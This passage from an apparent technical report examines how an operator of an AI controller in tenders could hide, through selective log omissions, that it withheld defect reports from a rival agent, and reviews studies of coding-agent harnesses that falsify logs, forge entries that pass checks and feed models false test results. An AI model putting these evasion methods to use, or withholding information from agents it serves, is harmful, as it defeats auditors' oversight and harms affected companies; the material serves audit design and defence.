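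The corollaries still hold if the operator can invent entries, because this only adds to the histories that could have produced the same log. The proof of a violation becomes weaker, since an entry in the operator's log no longer guarantees that the event happened, although an operator has little reason to invent evidence against itself. More importantly, the operator can hide a missing delivery with a false entry, so the auditor can't rely on the operator for the record of what reached Agent 3.

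Zhao's idea of independence may also be too loose for this purpose. In the email example, the independent writers are other teams at the same company. If the whole company profits when Agent 1 wins, its IT department has the same conflict of interest as the team that runs the controller.

### How 28 missing entries change the results

In the complete log, the controller delivered 48 of the 80 reports on Agent 3's lots. Suppose the harness never writes the entries for 28 of the 32 omissions, 23 from large tenders and 5 from small ones. The log then contains 52 affected lots for Agent 3, and every entry in it is true.

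| Measure | Complete log | Log without the 28 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Defect reports withheld from Agent 3 | 32 | 4 |
| Agent 3's delivery rate | 60% | 92% |
| Gap between Agents 2 and 3 | 35 points (*z* = 5.3) | 3 points (*z* = 0.6) |
| Breaches of the disclosure rule, all agents | 45 | 17 |
| Reports withheld from Agent 3 in large tenders | 67% | 8% |
| Reports withheld from Agent 3 in small tenders | 18% | 8% |
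| Difference in the operator's mean margin, withheld minus delivered | 5 | 1 |

The last row assumes that the four remaining cases had typical margins for tenders of their size.

Agent 3 now seems to have missed four reports, the same number as Agent 2, and chance easily explains the gap between their delivery rates. The controller no longer seems to withhold more when more is at stake. Four cases are also too few to estimate how much the missing reports harmed Agent 3. The omissions affect even replay, since an auditor can't replay a decision that has no snapshot.

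The claim that the controller makes every required delivery still fails, because 17 breaches remain. To support it, the operator would have to leave out all 45 breaches. A claim about rates requires fewer omissions. To make it appear that each agent received at least 95% of its reports, the operator only has to omit two more of Agent 3's missed deliveries, which would leave 48 deliveries out of 50, or 96%.

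The 28 entries are less than 5% of the 600, so an operator could truthfully describe its log as more than 95% complete. An auditor reassured by that figure would miss nearly all the evidence about Agent 3.

### Targeted omission and random loss

Random loss of the same size would do much less damage. Let *k_d* be the share of delivered cases that the log retains, and *k_w* the share of withheld cases. Then

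measured odds of delivery = true odds × *k_d* / *k_w*

Agent 3's true odds of delivering are 48 to 32, or 1.5. With the targeted omissions, *k_d* is 1 and *k_w* is 4/32, so the measured odds are 12, eight times the true odds. Random loss reduces both shares by about the same amount and leaves the odds roughly unchanged. If the log lost 28 of Agent 3's 80 entries at random, about 31 of the remaining 52 would be deliveries, still about 60%, and *z* would fall only from 5.3 to about 5.1.

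Losses from the availability record are also harder to notice than losses from the delivery record. A missing delivery entry makes the controller look worse, so the operator has good reason to correct it. If a withheld report's entry is missing from the availability record, the auditor has no sign that the report existed, because the delivery record has no entry for it either.

### Gaps that nobody intended

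Ordinary engineering choices can leave similar gaps. To save storage, an operator may keep only a sample of its traces. A random 10% sample would contain about eight affected lots each for Agents 2 and 3, too few to establish even a 35-point difference. A filter can do more harm by introducing bias. One that keeps only runs with a controller message or an error discards the tenders in which the controller sent Agent 3 nothing and no error occurred.

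Short retention also shrinks the sample. If the 200 tenders take place over ten months and the operator keeps each log for only one month, the auditor again has about eight affected lots for each of the two agents. Uneven retention can be worse. Context snapshots are large and sensitive, so an operator might delete them after a week but keep the smaller messages for a year. The auditor would then know what the controller sent but not what it had withheld.

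Operators also have a legitimate reason to trim their logs, because searching a long one can be slow. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports that finding the oldest record among 50,000 lines took 676 milliseconds in the tested system, and still took 228 milliseconds after an improvement to the search.

Jing also measured how many records the log lost when several processes wrote to it at once. Records disappeared without warning, although the log was complete in the main benchmark, which ran one case at a time.

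| Simultaneous writers | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The test also left 12 broken lines, which the log-reading software skipped without warning. When each process had to wait its turn and confirm that its record had reached the disk, the test lost no records in five repetitions at each load, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The study, which has a single author, used one Windows computer, so the percentages may differ considerably on other systems.

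Overload could bias an audit of gating because it is likely to occur in large tenders, where the controller withheld most of Agent 3's reports. If the log lost 31% of the entries for large tenders and none for small ones, Agent 3's measured delivery rate would rise from 60% to about 64%. Targeted omission raises it to 92%, so overload would be a poor explanation for a gap that had almost vanished.

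A hash chain doesn't necessarily reveal that records were lost before being written. If the software adds each record to the chain only when writing it, a record lost before then leaves no break. Numbering each event as it occurs, before its record is queued for writing, would leave a gap in the numbers when a record is lost. This helps an honest operator find faults in its own logging, but a dishonest operator can omit an event before it is numbered.

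## Checking the log against a record the controller does not write

An operator can leave an event out of its log before any hash or sequence number covers it, so an auditor needs a second record of the same events. That record must come from a second writer, a party whose record neither the controller nor its operator controls. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a second record adds. It studied coding agents rather than controllers that brief other agents, but the logs have the same weakness.

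### Logs with only one writer

Dai and colleagues first searched the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Three frameworks wrote their own append-only logs, and the other 13 had no append-only log. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the frameworks and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A DeepSeek model agreed on 15 of the 16. Human annotators checked only other properties, and the search left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

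One experiment tested whether a hash chain would help, using a version of aider, a coding harness, that was modified to falsify its log during the run. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence claiming that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered whatever the harness wrote.

Logs can also lose events without sabotage. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs of the unmodified software with GPT-5.5, 19 logs lacked tool calls the model had made. Of 412 calls, 37 were missing. Of those, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 had an argument the harness rejects, and 2 had no known explanation. If a controller tried to brief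 three agents in one reply, a harness like this would not record the attempt.

Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered logs would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. These logs looked complete, so a reader couldn't tell which logs were faulty.

### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether models and people could spot a false log by reading it. They ran five harnesses twice on each of 14 programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs. In the first experiment, three models read the logs, along with the failing test's output from before the run and the final code changes, and had to name the fault that the agent had worked on. In the second, they had to decide whether someone had altered a log, using 115 logs with one change each and the 115 originals. People also took part in both experiments. Five annotators each read one log per programming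 task in the first, and three annotators judged each of the 230 logs in the second.

| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered logs | Flagged unaltered logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| Human majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The logs helped models identify the fault, which no model did in more than 17% of runs when given only the final code. They were much less useful for detecting alterations. Gemini caught most of them but also flagged two in five of the originals. These rates apply to careful forgeries, which the researchers had refined over five rounds until a Claude model shown both versions side by side could no longer reliably pick the altered one.

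Omissions were hard to detect. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's logs were faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude flagged the invented sentence in all 14 logs that contained it. DeepSeek called 11 of those 14 logs unfaithful, the same as for honest logs, so it couldn't tell the two apart. An audit of gating mostly concerns omissions, so it can't rely on a model to notice what is missing by reading the controller's log.

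The models also overstated how well their answers were supported. They had to quote the passages behind their answers and classify whether each answer rested on more than the agent's own words. Claude classified 87% of its answers this way, while a mechanical rule put the figure at 69%. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. The rule was lenient because it counted tool output that the harness itself had filed. An auditor who uses a model to summarise a log should therefore check separately who wrote each passage the model cites.

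### Comparing two records in both directions

Every harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings, so Dai and colleagues recorded events at those two points. A proxy, a program that relays traffic, logged every request to the model and every reply. Other software logged the processes the agent started and the files it changed. These entries went into a ledger, where the harness could not change or delete them. In the first runs a harness could have added false entries, though none did. Separate database accounts prevented this in the GPT-5.5 runs.

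If *L* is the set of entries in the harness's log and *S* is the set in the second record, the auditor looks at two differences:

- *S* − *L* contains events that the log leaves out.
- *L* − *S* contains entries that the second record does not support, such as inventions.

If an entry is rewritten, the original can show up in *S* − *L* and the new version in *L* − *S*. A short program makes the comparison by splitting each type of log into messages, tool calls and tool results, then looking for the same text in the other record. It ignores a few kinds of text that a harness legitimately writes itself. Running this comparison mattered more than giving the models the ledger to read. When they received the ledger along with the log, the share of runs in which they named the fault changed by two percentage points or less in the main set.

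| Test | Falsehoods found | Clean logs flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| aider falsifying its log during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered logs compared with their originals | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| Logs from DeepSeek runs, each read alone | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Logs from GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Logs from GPT-5.5 runs, two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

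The fourth test is the most convincing because the researchers fixed every rule before the runs. In the third test, they added more exemptions after reading the logs, and without them they would have flagged 37 clean logs. In the last test, they corrected the scoring of one log format after seeing the results. The planned script would have found 47 of the 56.

The comparison found missing tool calls in 15 of the 84 clean logs, all from SWE-agent. These were real omissions, so the count of false alarms is still zero. The rules were also strict enough to detect mismatched logs. When the researchers compared 199 clean logs with the ledger of a different task, the program flagged every one.

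The overhead was small. The ledger needs at least 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it checks, although the researchers' version took 2.78 times as much because it kept duplicates. The proxy delayed each model call by about a millisecond.

### Copied entries and false tool results

Two alterations went undetected in the fourth test. One was an omission, and the other changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool result of a run. The harness never sent that result back to the model, so the proxy had no copy to compare it with.

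Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to forge 100 entries that would pass. The program rejected all 65 entries that used new text. It accepted the other 35, which reused a genuine sentence from the same log, because it checked only whether the text existed somewhere in the ledger. A stricter version let each ledger passage support only one log entry. After a further repair, this version caught all 50 forgeries in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness.

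Suppose the controller sent a defect report to Agent 2, and the operator copies that log entry and changes the recipient to Agent 3. A program that compares only the text of the report would accept the copy. The auditor therefore has to match the recipient, time and message number as well as the text.

A harness can also give the model false results. In 14 runs, the researchers set a harness to change any failing test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. Three of the runs had no failing result to change. In the other 11, the proxy recorded the false result, so the log and the record of model traffic agreed. The environment record showed the change in all 11 because it included exit codes, numbers that show whether a program succeeded or failed. It produced no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

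The agent fixed the code anyway in 12 of the 14 runs. In the other two, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported from the log alone that the fault was still there. When it also received the ledger, it reported both faults as fixed. Two runs are too few to establish a rate, but they illustrate how a second copy of a false statement can be mistaken for confirmation.

Suppose that during a tender, the inspection database returns a defect report and the harness replaces it with "no reports for lot 3". The controller's model never receives the report, so the model provider's records match the harness's log. Only the database has a record of the report. A second writer therefore has to record information before the operator's software can change it.

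### Second writers in a multi-agent system

Few systems have a ledger like the one in the study, but other parties may already handle the same information.

| Second writer | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to the model and its replies | Items that the harness removed before the request, and calls to other providers |
| Message gateway | Messages between agents, with sender, recipient and time | Items nobody sent, and messages that took another route |
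| Tool and data servers | Queries, and the results they returned | What the harness did with the results, and anything from other sources |
| Receiving agents | What reached them, and when | What the controller had but didn't send them |

The model provider has the most detailed record. Its copies of the controller's requests contain the part of A(t) that the model read. If the receiving agents use the same provider, its copies of their requests contain the exact input each agent received, including messages that are encrypted in the developer's own history. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs in the fourth test, and each one matched the proxy's copy byte for byte. For the two harnesses they added later, which use a streaming connection, the provider returned only 192 of 268 copies for one and 234 of 316 for the other, but all the returned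 copies matched.

They looked up each call by its identifier. That would not be enough if the operator is under suspicion, because an auditor who takes the identifiers from the operator's log can't find the calls that the log omits. The provider has to supply a list of every call on the operator's account, and even that would miss calls made through a second account.

In the study by Dai and colleagues, the program did not check the prompts that a harness writes to a model. A subagent often receives the controller's information through such a prompt, so an audit of gating would also have to compare the briefing in the controller's log with the prompt in the recipient's model request. The study did not test this comparison.

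A message gateway is simpler because it only has to keep a copy of whatever passes through. In Zhao's example, three systems keep separate records of one email. The agent logs the email and the permission it used to send it. The authorization server's record shows that a person approved the same recipient and attachment four seconds before delivery, and the mail gateway's hash of the attachment matches. Together, the records are enough to verify that email, but not the others sent that month. To make such matching reliable, Zhao recommends putting a shared identifier on every send and having the gateway record which program sent the message. In a tender, the defect report could keep the same identifier from the inspection database to each agent's inbox.

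Gateways work only if messages have to pass through them. Dai and colleagues ensured this by making their proxy each harness's only network connection, and none of the 84 runs made an outside connection. Without such a restriction, a controller can use an unsanctioned channel. Zhao accepts that even a two-way comparison can't rule out that an action bypassed every recorded path.

### Reconciling the tender log

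Suppose the inspector's database keeps its own list of the reports it gave the controller, and Agent 3's company keeps its inbox. The database lists 80 reports on Agent 3's lots, and the inbox contains 48 of them. The controller withheld the other 32, which the auditor can identify by comparing these two records, without using the operator's log.

The auditor can then compare the operator's log with both records. If the harness never wrote the entries for 28 of the omissions, the log lists only 52 of the 80 reports, and the 28 missing arrivals appear in *S* − *L*. If the operator invented 28 deliveries, the log shows 76 deliveries while the inbox contains 48, and the false entries appear in *L* − *S*. The operator's log could be identical whether the controller received 52 reports or 80, but the inspector's list would differ, so the identical-records proof no longer prevents a verdict.

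Even if the inspector kept no list, the other agents' inboxes can help, because the controller sent the same reports to them. Dropping only Agent 3's entries would leave 28 tenders with two entries instead of three, so we assume the operator also dropped the entries for Agents 1 and 2. If either of those agents received a report, its inbox contains a document that names Agent 3's lot and doesn't appear in the log.

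Agent 1 received the report in 175 of the 200 tenders. If its deliveries were independent of the 28 omissions, its inbox would expose about 24 of them on average (28 × 175/200).

| Inbox | Reports received | Expected number of the 28 exposed | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 175 of 200 | About 24 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 100 of 200 | 14 | 0 |
| Agents 1 and 2 together | | About 26 | 3 |

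The last column shows how much the results depend on deliveries being independent. Agent 1 missed the report in 25 tenders, and if all 25 were among the 28, its inbox would expose only the other 3. Deliveries might be correlated in this way if, for instance, the controller tends to withhold long reports from everyone.

The larger problem is that Agent 1 belongs to the operator, which can delete messages from Agent 1's inbox as easily as entries from its own log. Agent 2's inbox is better evidence, even though it contains fewer reports. If that inbox reveals 14 of the 28 omissions, Agent 3's measured delivery rate falls from 92% to 73% (48 of 66), while Agent 2's stays at about 95%. A gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one audit in 1,000.

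Much less evidence would be enough to show that the log is incomplete. If an inbox exposes each omission with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that it exposes at least one of the 28 is

1 − (1 − *q*)²⁸

Even an agent that received only one report in ten would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one omission. A single unlogged report shows that the operator's log is incomplete, though the cause may be a fault rather than deliberate concealment.

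### Signed messages and receipts

Inboxes can also be unreliable. Agent 3's company might delete a report and claim it never arrived, hoping for compensation after a bad bid. Agent 2's company competes with both the others and might forge a document to discredit the operator, or decline to open its inbox.

If the operator's harness signs every message, Agent 2 can't forge one, and if the recipient's harness signs a receipt, the operator can't falsely claim a delivery. Numbering the messages to each agent lets the agent detect a missing one, since an agent that has messages 14 and 16 can tell that it lacks 15. Numbering doesn't reveal a report that the controller never put in a message, so the auditor still needs evidence from the inspector or another recipient that the report existed.

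A missing receipt may mean that the operator didn't send the report or that Agent 3's company refused to acknowledge it. A gateway that neither company controls can show which happened, because its copy shows whether the report was sent. Like the delivery record, the receipt should identify the step at which the agent's model first read the message.

### What a second record cannot supply

A second writer can only record information that passes through it. Like the availability record, its record omits what the operator's staff know and what the model's weights encode. If Agent 1's company pays for a private inspection and keeps the results on its own server, they may never pass through any of the four second writers.

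The second writer may also share the operator's interests. A company that runs a controller on its own model is both the operator and the provider, so the provider's copies are not independent. Two bidders can agree to hide reports from a third and keep their inboxes closed. Dai and colleagues assumed that the operator was honest and that only the harness might lie, an assumption that an auditor of a market operator usually can't make. They acknowledge that the ledger is only a consistency check under the operator's control if the operator can rewrite it and no outside copy exists.

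A second record also doesn't show why the controller left something out. An auditor can use it to confirm which reason code the controller gave and that nobody changed it later, but not that this was the real reason. If the controller gave no reason, the second writer has none to record, and the auditor can only compare agents and run tests with altered incentives.

The study was also limited to five harnesses, one operator and 14 programming tasks of at most seven minutes each. A controller that runs tenders for months will produce more paraphrase, more compaction and more messages between companies. Even in this study, one harness logged only shortened versions of long files, and the comparison reported the difference in 6 of 28 clean logs. A tender log that stores summaries of 300-page bundles would probably produce many more such reports, and the auditor would have to examine each one.

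The main drawback is weaker privacy. The availability record already puts the bidders' confidential data in one place, and each second writer adds another place from which someone could steal the data and another party that might misuse it. Keeping the records longer makes an audit more useful but increases both risks.

Hashes can reduce the exposure. Before the run, the auditor gives every writer the same secret key, and each writer uses it to compute a hash of every item it handles. The auditor compares the hashes and asks for the text only where they differ. The key stops outsiders from guessing a price and checking it against the hash, although the writers still can. A summary's hash won't match the original's, so the auditor would have to read the summaries. Second writers can also store only the few kinds of document that the disclosure rules require an agent to receive.

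### Who should keep the log

International guidance on managing AI agents, which came out of a 2026 meeting of researchers, companies and government bodies in Singapore, makes whoever operates the orchestration layer of a multi-agent system responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across agents and organisations. This is sensible for this part of the work, because the operator of the controller is often the only party that deals with every agent. It is therefore best placed to set common identifiers, message formats and a numbering system. Without these, an auditor might have accurate records but no way to match them.

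In the tenders, however, the operator of the orchestration layer also owns Agent 1 and profits from the conduct that the records are supposed to reveal. If the operator combines everyone's records into one trail, it can make the trail coherent by removing whatever doesn't fit.

Elsewhere, the guidance advises that monitoring for changes in an agent's behaviour should run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports. But an operator can follow this advice using its own monitoring software, which protects the operator from a faulty controller but doesn't protect other companies from the operator.

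Whether the operator can keep the records used to audit it therefore depends on whose interests are at stake. When one company runs the controller and all the agents for its own purposes, it has good reason to want an accurate log. A proxy run outside the harness, as in the study, would catch most omissions and false entries in the harness's log. When agents belong to different companies, the operator can still coordinate the records, but it should not hold the only copy of any record that could contradict it.

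For the tenders, this means the inspector keeps the list of reports it supplied, each bidder keeps its own inbox, and a party without a stake in the bidding runs the gateway. The operator keeps its log and the common index, and sends regular checkpoints to the others. The auditor collects each record directly from its writer and matches them. Before the first tender, the operator also has to authorise the model provider to release its records to the auditor. As the provider's customer, the operator might otherwise be able to refuse access after a complaint, which would leave the provider's copies of little use.

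Small bidders that lack the staff to keep a reliable inbox could pay the gateway to store signed copies for them. That makes the gateway more valuable to an attacker and gives it more influence over the result, so at least some bidders should keep their own copies.
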